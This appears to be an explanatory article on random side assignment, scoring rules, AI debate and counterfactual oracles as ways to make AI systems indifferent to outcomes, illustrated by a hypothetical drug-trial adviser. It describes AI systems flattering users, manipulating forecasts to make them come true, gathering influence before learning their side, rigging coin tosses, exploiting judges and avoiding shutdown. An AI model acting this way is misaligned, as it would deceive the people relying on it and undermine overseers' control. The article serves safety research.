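# Random side assignment as a way to make AI systems indifferent to outcomes

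## What are outcome indifference and random side assignment?

Random side assignment is a way of setting up an artificial intelligence (AI) system's rewards so that chance decides which side the system is on. The side can be the answer it argues for, the role it plays, or whether it gains or loses from a given result. The purpose is outcome indifference, which means that the system gains nothing by bringing about one result rather than another. AI safety researchers care about this because a system's answers affect the world. If its reward depends on what happens next, it has a reason to give whatever answer leads to the outcome with the higher reward.

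An AI adviser might have to say whether a new drug will pass its trial, meaning that the trial runs to its end and shows a significant benefit. Investors, the drug's maker and prospective patients would all act on its answer. Start-ups already do this job by simulating trials on virtual patients, as described in KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters story from October 2026. The firms say the simulations help to decide which drug programs go forward and what a takeover target is worth. General-purpose language models can also do the job passably. In *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored about 74% on whether a drug would significantly beat its comparator, where guessing would score 50%.

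The adviser's answer could also change the result. A pessimistic forecast that keeps patients and money away could end the trial of a good drug. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, sorted the recorded reasons why 434 late-stage cancer trials had stopped early. Trouble enrolling patients accounted for 28.1% of the stops, administrative, business or funding reasons for 16.6%, and a drug that was not working for 15.7%.

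### What the adviser stands to gain

An outcome is a state of the world, or a verdict, that a system's output might influence. The drug's passing and an investor's decision to believe the adviser are both outcomes. A stake is the difference in the system's reward between one outcome and another. The adviser's stakes depend on what it is rewarded for.

Suppose readers rate the answer as soon as they have read it, and the rating is the reward. The trial result arrives years later and doesn't affect the reward, so the adviser has a stake in the reader's reaction but not in the trial. If the reader founded the company that makes the drug, predicting that the drug will pass probably earns the highest reward. Developers do train models on roughly this kind of approval. In the usual method, described in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), human labelers compare pairs of responses, and a reward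 model learns from their rankings to give each response a score, which serves as the reward. Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. An adviser with a stake in approval might come to behave like the GPT-4o update that OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them on to impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release.

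If the adviser is instead rewarded for convincing the investor, a true argument earns it no more than an invented one that convinces equally well. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on political issues with 76,977 participants. Further training raised the models' persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

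Wanting to look reliable can create a similar stake even when nobody rewards agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) proves that truthful reporting is never the best policy for a company that cares how reliable its model looks to users who are unsure how reliable it is. The best policy is to exaggerate if users check answers regardless of content. If they check surprising answers more often and the company advertises high enough precision, the best policy is to shift answers toward what users already believe.

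A reward for being right gives the adviser a reason to study the drug, but it is also the only one of these rewards that gives the adviser a stake in how the trial turns out. Once the adviser has predicted a pass, it gets more reward if the drug passes, and it gets the same reward whether its prediction caused the pass or would have been correct anyway.

Accuracy measures can miss this, as an example from medicine shows. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a survival model to ration radiotherapy among end-stage cancer patients, treating those the model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors have worse forecasts, so they go untreated. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the people it would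 have helped. They die sooner, as predicted, and the model still separates long from short survivors as well as before. This model isn't trying to make its forecasts come true, but a system that was trying to would score no worse for it.

Outcome indifference means that a system has no stake in the outcome, so it never chooses an action to bring about a particular outcome. An indifferent adviser may still influence the trial, since people read its answers, but it does not choose those answers for that effect.

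Indifference alone is easy to achieve. An adviser that gets the same reward for every answer has no stake in the outcome, but it also has no reason to look at the data. A flat reward provides no accuracy incentive, which is the extra reward a system expects from reporting what it believes rather than something else. The hard part is removing the stake while keeping the accuracy incentive, and the ordinary way of scoring forecasts creates both.

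### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the adviser answers with a probability. A proper scoring rule is a score for forecasts whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true belief, provided the forecast does not affect the event. If every other report does strictly worse, the rule is strictly proper. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, write as

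S(f, y) = −(f − y)²

where f is the reported probability that the drug passes, and y is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores −1. If the adviser believes that the drug has a 70% chance, its options look like this:

| Reported probability | Score if the drug passes | Score if it fails | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
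| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −1 | −0.30 |

The honest report of 0.7 has the best expected score. In general, a forecaster who believes p and reports f lowers their expected score by (f − p)², so the accuracy incentive against reporting 0.9 is 0.04, and the incentive against claiming certainty is 0.09.

Fezzi shows how the rule treats overconfidence in practice. Four models forecast whether each of 675 cancer trials would run to completion, which is a different question from whether the drug works. In the version of the score without the minus sign, where lower is better, a constant forecast equal to the actual completion rate of 75.4% scores 0.185. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.101. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked the trials much better than chance but answered 0% or 100% for 85% of them, and its score of 0.223 was worse than the constant's. (The models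 recognized many of the trials from training, so these figures flatter their foresight.)

The scores in the table also give the adviser a stake in whether the drug passes. An adviser that has reported 0.7 will score −0.09 if the drug passes and −0.49 if it fails, so it is 0.40 better off with a pass. The stake is 0.80 at a report of 0.9 and zero only at a report of 0.5.

This would be harmless if the adviser could not affect the trial, and the theory of scoring rules mostly assumes that it can't. Boeken and colleagues trace an explicit statement of that assumption to 1956. The assumption is false in the drug case. If a forecast of 0.9 would attract enough money and patients to raise the real chance of a pass from 0.7 to 0.9, the expected score for reporting 0.9 is −0.09. That is far better than the −0.21 for reporting 0.7 and leaving the chance at 0.7.

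A performative prediction is a forecast that changes the event it is about. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world through such forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proved that the forecast with the highest expected score generally doesn't match the forecaster's own beliefs, even after its effects are taken into account.

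### Reward and motive

The stakes and accuracy incentives in a reward scheme are separate from the preferences of the system it trains. Training makes behavior that earned a high reward more likely. When the trained adviser answers a real investor, there may be no reward, only the dispositions it acquired in training.

Those dispositions need not match the scheme that produced them. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that pressure to win approval gradually makes agreeableness one of the model's own objectives. An adviser whose early raters were hopeful drug executives might keep favoring good news even after its developers switched to Brier scores. An adviser may also lack a disposition that its reward would favor. Rewarding it for being right gives it a stake in the trial, but if it never had a chance to influence a trial during training, it may never have learned to try.

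Saying that an arrangement makes a system indifferent can mean either that the reward gives the system no stake in the outcome or that the resulting system has no preference between outcomes. Assigning sides by coin toss directly affects only the reward. Whether the system also ends up without a preference depends on how training works and on what the system had already learned.

### Sides by lot

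People have long assigned sides this way. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions that randomly assign experienced debaters to one side of a motion, and found that debaters tend to persuade themselves of the side they drew. Moot courts, where law students argue mock appeals, also assign sides without asking the advocates what they believe. A judge who knows that a speaker's side was drawn at random can mark the speech for skill and ignore conviction. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) point out that outside competitions, too, people often set up a debate between parties with no earlier tie to either position, expecting that whoever has the right side will generally have more and better arguments.

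An AI system's side is the answer, role or sign of reward under which it is scored in one episode, meaning one round of task, response and reward. Random side assignment uses a chance event that the system cannot influence, such as a coin flip, to choose the side. The hope is that whatever the system would gain from an outcome if the coin lands heads, it would lose if the coin lands tails.

Many of these schemes are also zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) formally defines debate between AI systems as such a game. If two advisers argue about the drug and the winner gets 1 while the loser gets −1, the rewards always add up to zero, but that does not make either adviser indifferent. The one arguing for a pass gets 2 more points if the judge, the person or weaker model that decides the debate, sides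 with it than if the judge sides with its opponent.

Four arrangements make the system's reward depend partly on chance. They are different interventions, so applying a result about one to another requires a separate argument.

In debate with assigned sides, each system argues for a randomly assigned answer. For example, one adviser might argue that a drug will pass while its opponent argues that it will fail. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the underlying game in *AI safety via debate*, but in their version the debaters state their own answers, which may be the same.

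With a counterfactual oracle, whether anybody reads the answer depends on chance. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a design in which a rare random event, called an erasure, hides the adviser's forecast from people and sends it to an automatic scorer, which scores it once the trial result is known. In every other episode, people read the forecast and the adviser's reward is zero. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the same idea with a coin toss.

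When a model swaps between attacker and defender, its role in each episode is assigned at random. It may have to write a misleading dossier about the drug to draw out a harmful answer, or it may be the adviser that has to respond well. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes the contest as a zero-sum game in which a reward model rates each exchange from −1 to 1. The defender tries to raise the rating and the attacker tries to lower it. Current large-scale training can also use separate models for the two roles, as in *GPT-Red* (2026).

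With randomized rewards, the reward for a given result depends on chance. A coin flip might determine whether the adviser gains or loses 1 point if the drug passes, and the adviser might have to act before it learns how the coin landed.

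## Why does a fair coin cancel a preference between outcomes?

The randomized reward shows the cancellation most clearly. Under it, the adviser gains 1 point for a pass if the coin lands heads and loses 1 point for a pass if it lands tails. Suppose a glowing forecast, published before the toss, raises the chance of a pass from 0.7 to 0.9. The forecast raises the adviser's expected score by 0.2 points on heads and lowers it by 0.2 points on tails, so its average effect on the score is zero.

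The general proof is one line long. Let S be the side, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let v(o) be the value of outcome o, so that the reward is S·v(o). The adviser's action a may change the probabilities of the outcomes, but the coin doesn't affect them. Then

E[S·v(o) | a] = E[S] · E[v(o) | a] = 0 · E[v(o) | a] = 0

The first step holds because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. The result holds for every action, no matter how strongly it affects the outcome or how much the outcome is worth. Before the toss, an adviser that maximizes expected reward therefore has no reason to push the trial either way.

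### What the coin leaves in place

Most rewards are more complicated than S·v(o), but any reward that depends on a two-valued side splits into two parts. Let R(x, s) be the reward on side s, where x covers everything else that matters, such as the forecast and the trial result. Then

R(x, s) = C(x) + s·D(x)

C(x) = [R(x, +1) + R(x, −1)] / 2

D(x) = [R(x, +1) − R(x, −1)] / 2

Swapping the sides changes the sign of D, the opposed part, but doesn't change C, the shared part. With a fair coin, D therefore averages to zero and C stays the same.

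*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) uses the same algebra to split any two-player game into a zero-sum game and a team game in which both players get the same payoff. In its example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. One vendor earns $3 per customer and the other $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Acting separately, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. If a planner instead placed both carts before a coin flip decided which one she would own, she would care only about the average of the two profits. That average is $200 with both carts at the beach, but $340 with the $3 vendor at the beach and the other at the airport, so she would separate them. The coin removes her interest in one vendor beating the other and leaves only her interest in their joint profit.

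In a zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs add up to zero for every outcome. If a fair coin decides which seat a player takes, the player's expected payoff from each outcome is zero until it learns its seat, so it has no reason to prefer one outcome over another.

The coin preserves an accuracy incentive only if that incentive is in the shared part. Suppose developers reward the adviser with a Brier score and add a bonus of S points for a pass. The coin cancels the bonus and preserves the incentive to report honestly. But it also preserves the stake that the Brier score gives the adviser in the outcome, because that stake is in the shared part too. The developers could remove the stake by multiplying the Brier score by S, but then every forecast would have an expected reward of zero, and the adviser would have no reason to be accurate.

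### Naming a price

A bet shows the same loss of accuracy in a simpler setting. For example, a ticket might pay 1 if some event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An agent believes the event has probability 0.7, so it values the ticket at 0.7. It must name a price before it learns whether it will buy or sell at that price.

| Price named | Expected gain from buying | Expected gain from selling | A coin picks the side | An informed opponent picks the side |
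|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

If a fair coin picks the side, the agent's expected payoff is zero whatever price it names. It therefore has no reason to name 0.7 or to find out whether 0.7 is right. If studying the event takes any effort, the agent does better not to study it.

Designers of human institutions face a similar problem. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, examines rules that curb self-interest by leaving officials unsure who will gain from a decision. Assigning legislators to districts at random, for example, would weaken their incentive to pander to local voters. Vermeule argues that such rules also deprive officials of useful information and of a reason to act. He uses this to explain why the US Constitution applies more of these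 rules to Congress, which the Framers feared would be too active, than to the president or the courts.

In the last column of the table, an opponent who also knows that the ticket is worth 0.7 chooses the side. If the agent names a price of 0.6, the opponent buys, and the agent has to sell a ticket worth 0.7 for 0.6. If the agent names 0.9, the opponent sells, and the agent has to buy the ticket for 0.9. The agent expects to lose the difference between its price and its belief, so the honest price is best. The probabilist Bruno de Finetti used this game to define a person's probability for an event as the price they would name if someone else could choose the side.

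The opponent has to be well informed, though. Suppose the opponent thinks the ticket is worth only 0.5. If the agent names 0.51, the opponent sells and the agent expects a profit of 0.19, whereas the honest price of 0.7 would earn it nothing. The agent's best price is now just above its opponent's belief, and its own belief matters only because it is higher. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) notes that de Finetti recognized in 1981 that scoring people's forecasts gives them an incentive to report their probabilities, while asking them for fair prices does not.

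A proper scoring rule needs no opponent because it arranges the same bet differently. Suppose a machine draws a ticket's price at random, and the agent buys whenever the price is below the value it has reported. If the agent thinks a ticket is worth 0.7 but reports 0.6, it misses profitable tickets priced between 0.6 and 0.7. If it reports 0.9, it overpays for tickets priced between 0.7 and 0.9. Schervish and colleagues write a large family of scoring rules as a sum over such prices, in which each bad purchase and each missed bargain counts as a loss. If every price has the same weight, the sum is the Brier score. The agent therefore does best by reporting honestly when the price is random and its report determines its side, but it has no such incentive when its report sets the price and its side is random. However, an agent that holds tickets wants the event to happen, so this incentive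 for accuracy still gives it a stake in the outcome.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses the version with an opponent in a form of debate between AI systems. One system, the estimator, gives the probability that a claim is true. Its opponent, the prover, answers +1 to indicate that the probability is too low, −1 that it is too high, or 0 that it is about right. In the final round, a human judges the claim as 1 for true or 0 for false. The prover earns its answer multiplied by the judgment minus the probability, and the estimator loses the same amount. For example, if the estimator gives 0.6, the prover answers +1 and the human judges the claim true, the prover gains 0.4.

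The estimator can avoid losing to the prover on average even when it doesn't know which claims are true. Suppose one of 20 claims is false and neither system can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a 95% chance of being true. A prover that picks a claim and answers +1 will then gain 0.05 nineteen times out of twenty and lose 0.95 once, so it gains nothing on average. The estimator's probabilities only need to be accurate enough that the prover can't find an error to exploit, so a weaker prover gives the estimator less incentive to be accurate.

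In the bet and the debate, a score or an opponent gives the AI system a reason to be accurate. Choosing its side by coin flip doesn't give it another reason to be accurate, and can remove an existing one.

### Conditions for the cancellation

The proof makes several assumptions, and a small departure from any of them can restore a stake.

The coin must be fair. If S is +1 with probability q, the expected reward is (2q − 1)·v(o), so a coin that lands heads 51% of the time leaves the adviser with 2% of its original stake. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) established from 350,757 flips that real coins have a slight bias, in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*. Even a 2% stake matters if everything else in the reward has canceled, because it is then the only thing left for the adviser to maximize.

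The coin cancels the preference only if the payoffs on heads and tails are equal and opposite. If a pass earns 1 point on heads but loses only 0.8 on tails, the adviser expects to gain 0.1 from a pass, so it prefers one. The preference would be stronger if the training program replaced negative rewards with zero. A pass would then earn 1 point on heads and lose nothing on tails, so the adviser would expect to gain 0.5, half of the stake.

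The agent must also be unable to predict or influence the toss. An adviser that guesses the toss correctly 60% of the time, perhaps because it has learned a flaw in the random number generator, can push for a pass when it expects heads and for a failure when it expects tails.

An agent's influence over its reward can do damage even when it doesn't change the odds. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that is about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, the agent plays white and earns 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and earns 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without changing which color it plays. Each reward has a one-half chance of applying whether or not the agent swaps. But the agent swaps because it would then earn its reward by losing, which is much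 easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues call this arrangement "unriggable" because the agent cannot shift the average of its possible rewards, but they show that the agent can still manipulate it. They propose a stricter standard under which the reward depends only on facts outside the agent's control.

The coin must also not affect the outcome through other people. Suppose the drug's investors see the toss and ignore the adviser on tails, when it would gain from a failure. A glowing forecast then raises the chance of a pass by 0.2 on heads and not at all on tails. The adviser therefore expects to gain 0.1 by writing one, even though it could not predict or influence the toss.

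A fair coin cancels a preference between outcomes only if the agent's attitude to risk doesn't create a new one. Suppose that losing a point matters twice as much to the adviser as gaining one. A pass means an even chance of +1 or −1, which the adviser values at −0.5, while a failure is worth 0 for certain, so the adviser would prefer the drug to fail. Developers could fix this case by valuing a pass at +0.5 and a failure at −0.5, since both results would then carry the same gamble. But if a third outcome, such as a trial that stops early, is valued at 0, the adviser would prefer that outcome because it carries no gamble. Small payoffs help if the agent's attitude to risk changes smoothly with the amount at stake, but they don't help an agent that counts every loss double.

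Finally, the agent must act before it knows its side. An adviser that has seen the coin land tails loses a point if the drug passes, so it has a full stake in the drug failing. Even before the toss, an agent may want influence that it can use once it knows its side.

### Coin tosses in training

The proof holds on average, but training uses a finite number of tosses. After n tosses, the average of S is typically about 1/√n from zero, which is 0.1 after 100 episodes and 0.01 after 10,000. In a short training run, the adviser could by chance earn noticeably more from passes than from failures, or the reverse.

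In math experiments, even random rewards can change a model a great deal. Usually, a model writes several answers to each problem, a program marks them, and training makes the better-marked answers more likely. Researchers replaced the marks with coin tosses. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training on the coin tosses raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct marks. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

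Researchers disagree about why random rewards improved Qwen's test results. One cause may be clipping, which limits how far a single update can change the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) shows that clipping leaves a net push toward words the model already considers likely, even if the rewards are random. Under this explanation, the push helped Qwen retrieve test answers it had memorized. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen could reconstruct 54.6% of the test problems from the first 60% of each one, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Other researchers think the clipping effect is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes experiments in which random rewards didn't reliably improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it.

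Memorization can't explain all of the gains, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two snapshots of the same OLMo-2 model 16 times each, using identical answers and identical coin tosses. The earlier snapshot came from the end of the model's general training, and the later one from soon after it had moved on to more selective, task-focused data. When the earlier snapshot had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. Results varied widely between runs, and in its best run the later snapshot rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. Mao and colleagues prove that the tosses carried no information about which answers were correct, and they attribute the gains to abilities that the model already had but wasn't fully using.

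If random rewards can bring out an unused skill, they might also strengthen a model's existing preference between outcomes. This is a conjecture, since these experiments rewarded answers to mathematics problems and attached no outcome to the coin. Still, an average reward of zero doesn't guarantee that training leaves the model's preferences unchanged.

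## What does an agent want before and after it learns its side?

An adviser that doesn't know how the coin will land has no reason to push the drug trial toward a pass or a failure. It may still want the ability to push the trial either way, because it will have a use for that ability once it learns its side.

### Armstrong's resource-gathering agent

In a post listed in *forum digest corrigibility utility indifference and related control ideas* (2015), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described an agent that will learn tomorrow whether it wants to maximize or minimize some quantity u, with a 50% chance of each. Suppose u is the number of paperclips in the world. The agent gains nothing by making paperclips today, since it is just as likely to want fewer of them tomorrow as more. But money and machinery would help it pursue either goal, so it collects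 them today.

Armstrong (2015) explained in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that the values an agent has now can conflict with the ones it is due to acquire. An agent that already wanted paperclips, for example, would try to rig tomorrow's coin toss. To keep the agent from influencing the result, Armstrong suggested basing it on some fact about a distant galaxy that will reach Earth later.

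The resource-gathering agent cares what kind of power it gets. Armstrong imagined a committee that sets the proper number of paperclips in the world. The agent would try desperately to become its president, but would care much less about running the equivalent committee for staples. Similarly, if a coin flip decides which result of a drug trial the adviser wants, influence over the doctors who enroll the patients is useful to the adviser even before it learns how the coin landed.

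Armstrong's fix was to replace the single quantity with many possible goals, each exactly as likely as its opposite. An agent that might end up caring about paperclips, staples or almost anything else does better to collect resources useful for most goals. The goals have to differ substantially, since a thousand slight variations on counting paperclips are little different from one goal. Armstrong wanted a clean model of resource gathering, and hoped that designers might somehow subtract that drive from other agents. A commenter on the digest called the subtraction a poor idea. The fix makes things worse for a developer who wants a harmless adviser, because it replaces an interest in one drug trial with an interest in power generally.

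### What influence is worth

The size of the effect is easy to work out. Take the randomized reward again, with 1 point gained for a pass on heads and 1 point lost on tails. Suppose that, once the adviser has seen the coin, it can move the chance of a pass anywhere between l and h. On heads it will raise the chance to h and expect h points. On tails it will lower the chance to l and expect −l points. Before the toss, its expected reward is therefore

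½ · h + ½ · (−l) = (h − l)/2

If the adviser can move the chance between 0.4 and 0.6, this comes to 0.1. If it can move the chance between 0.1 and 0.9, it comes to 0.4. The adviser would give up as much as 0.3 points to get the wider range.

Only the width of the range matters. A range of 0.7 to 0.9 is also worth 0.1, so the adviser gains nothing from an optimistic forecast that raises both ends equally. The adviser still gains from widening the range, because the fair coin cancels only the value of shifting it.

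Early information about the coin is valuable for the same reason. An adviser that must act before the toss but can foresee the result expects to gain the full (h − l)/2. If it can only guess correctly 60% of the time, it expects a fifth of that, which is 0.08 with the wider range and 0.02 with the narrower one. A flaw in the random number generator therefore matters more as the adviser's influence grows.

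The same calculation applies to an advocate, with the judge's verdict as the outcome. Suppose an advocate earns 1 point for winning and nothing for losing. If it can push the probability that the judge rules the drug will pass as low as 0.4 or as high as 0.6, it wins 60% of the time whichever side it draws. If it can push that probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, it wins 90% of the time. Before the draw, the advocate doesn't prefer either verdict, but it has reason to want a judge who is easier to persuade. It might try to earn the judge's trust or learn the judge's weaknesses.

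An opponent can limit this incentive, because an advocate in a debate gains only from influence that its opponent can't match. If two advocates are equally good at persuading the same judge, a persuadable judge helps neither of them. In consultancy, the comparison condition in which a single model argues for one answer, no opponent offsets the model's influence.

### When the agent learns its side

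The kind of influence an agent wants depends on when it learns its side. Suppose the adviser can set the chance of a pass anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and could cultivate one of two contacts. A journalist who prints only good news about drugs would raise the top of the range to 0.9 and leave the bottom at 0.4. A hospital administrator who can speed up or slow down enrollment would widen the range to 0.1–0.9.

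| When the adviser learns its side | Value of the journalist | Value of the administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Before any action; it gains from a pass | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Before any action; it gains from a failure | 0 | 0.30 |
| After choosing a contact but before using it | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| After its last action | 0 | 0 |

An adviser that knows its side from the start wants whatever helps that side and places no value on a contact who can only help the other side.

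If the adviser learns its side midway, it starts by looking for influence that works in both directions, so it values the administrator twice as much as the journalist. Once it sees the coin, it favors one side and can use the influence it has already gathered. This may be the most worrying timing, because anyone who checks the adviser for bias before the toss will find none.

An adviser that learns its side only after its last action is indifferent throughout, so neither contact is worth anything to it. But it can't be an advocate, since it doesn't know which answer to argue for. Developers could ask it to write a case for each side, but if its reward is only the coin's sign times the outcome, it has no reason to write either case well.

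In debates with assigned sides, the debaters must know their sides before they argue, so they favor those sides throughout. Random assignment only prevents them from being consistently rewarded, over many debates, for favoring passes or failures. Between debates, a system that plans ahead is in the same position as Armstrong's agent.

Some of the preparation such a system would do is useful. If it might have to argue either side, it has a reason to read the trial data and find the best arguments for both. But studying the judge's prejudices would also prepare it for both sides, and the coin flip gives it no reason to study the data instead. Its choice depends on which would influence the verdict more.

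### The power-seeking theorems

A well-known set of theorems deals with a similar situation. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, modeled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They defined the power of a state s by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over a range of possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

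R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V\*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent must stay forever, has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two random numbers is higher on average than a single one.

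The coin toss is a special case with only two possible reward functions, one the negative of the other. The best rewards the adviser can get under the two functions average (h − l)/2. So before the toss, the adviser maximizes what Turner and colleagues call average optimal value, from which they derive their measure of power.

Turner and colleagues mostly prove theorems about agents that already know their reward function. They take any reward function and consider every way of reshuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and going right offers a copy of every option on the left plus some extra ones. If a reward function favors going left, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that favors going right. So at least as many reshuffles favor right as favor left. They use similar reasoning to show that most reward functions favor avoiding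 shutdown, if the agent cares only about its long-run average reward and shutdown is a state it can never leave.

"Most" here can mean as little as half. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the figure to at least three-quarters in a toy environment. That environment has four states where the agent can stay forever, and only one of them is shutdown.

The original theorems assume that the agent acts optimally, that it can observe its whole environment, and that the smaller set of options exactly matches part of the larger one. Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers* replaces optimality with the weaker condition that changing some setting of the agent, such as its goal, can redirect its choices. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) assumes that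 training gives an agent some goal consistent with its training rewards. Under further simplifying assumptions, it proves that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation.

Critics doubt that these results predict much about real AI systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on the values it has, so an agent that wants to shut down has no reason to survive just because most reshuffles of its values would favor survival. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that the theorems ignore the choices designers make. Both objections are much weaker when developers assign sides at random, because the developers have deliberately given the agent two opposite goals with equal probability, and the agent has to plan for both.

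In another objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can wander through but never leave. If we count options as the theorems do, most reward functions would favor going in. Developers could then make agents harmless by offering them a Dreamland where they only count sheep. But if a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either. An adviser waiting for its coin toss would stay out of Dreamland, because counting sheep gives it no control over the drug trial. Armstrong's agent with many possible goals, however, might go in if enough of those goals were about sheep.

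Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim about power. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can bring about. If one option's range includes all of another's and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the option with the larger range. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no general measure of this kind can rank every pair of options. The adviser has a simpler problem because it knows its goal except for the sign. It prefers a range of 0.4 to 0.9 over one of 0.1 to 0.5, even though neither contains the other, because the first is wider.

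A separate question is how far an agent would go to get power. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires would lean toward choices that leave it more choices later, but not toward survival or resources as such. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help most people, yet few try to become one because they would have to give up too much. Thorstad similarly argues that wanting to keep options open falls far short of being willing to disempower humanity. These points apply to the coin toss. The adviser stands to gain 0.3 points from the hospital administrator, so it won't cultivate that contact if the effort or risk outweighs that gain.

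Turner later argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained systems don't generally aim at reward. If so, a trained adviser won't seek influence before the toss unless training has taught it to plan that way.

### Removing the reason to prepare

Developers can try to make influence gathered before the toss worthless, for example by keeping episodes short. *MONA* (2025) describes a method that trains an agent only on the reward for its next action and ignores anything that action makes possible later. An adviser trained this way gets no credit for making a contact that it will use in a later step.

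An adviser trained on short episodes also gets no credit when a useful long-term plan works out. *MONA* therefore has an overseer reward actions that look likely to lead to good results later. The adviser can then be only as farsighted as its overseer, and *MONA* acknowledges that very long or consequential single steps are hard to judge. Short episodes also don't make the adviser less partisan once it knows its side.

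Developers could instead stop the adviser from carrying resources between episodes by erasing its memory and cutting off its contacts. But then it would forget what it had learned about the drug as well as the judge, and it couldn't follow a trial that lasts several years. It would also keep any skill at persuasion it acquired in training, because that skill is part of the model.

If the judge is fixed, such as a model that developers leave unchanged throughout training, the advocate can't make it more persuadable. But the developers also can't correct the judge's mistakes, and the advocate has thousands of episodes in which to find them. As the advocate learns what works, h − l can grow even though the judge stays the same. Human judges can't be held fixed, since they remember earlier debates and may come to trust a particular system. Developers could bring in new judges for each debate,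 but would then lose the experience that helps a judge spot a bad argument.

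## Does winning a debate require being right?

An advocate gains less from studying a judge's weaknesses when the judge is hard to fool, but that alone gives the advocate no reason to care which answer is true. Whether debate rewards accuracy depends on who chooses the answers and on how hard it is to defend a false one.

### The debate game

Irving and colleagues proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems see the same question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

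Suppose the question is whether an early trial showed that a drug works. Alice answers yes. Bob answers no, because many patients who got worse dropped out. Alice replies that the analysis counted every dropout as a failure. The judge hasn't studied the trial but can check that one point. If Alice is right about it and Bob has no reply, Bob loses. The debate follows a single line of argument, so it can be short even when the full case for an answer is very long. After training, developers can ask for an answer without a debate.

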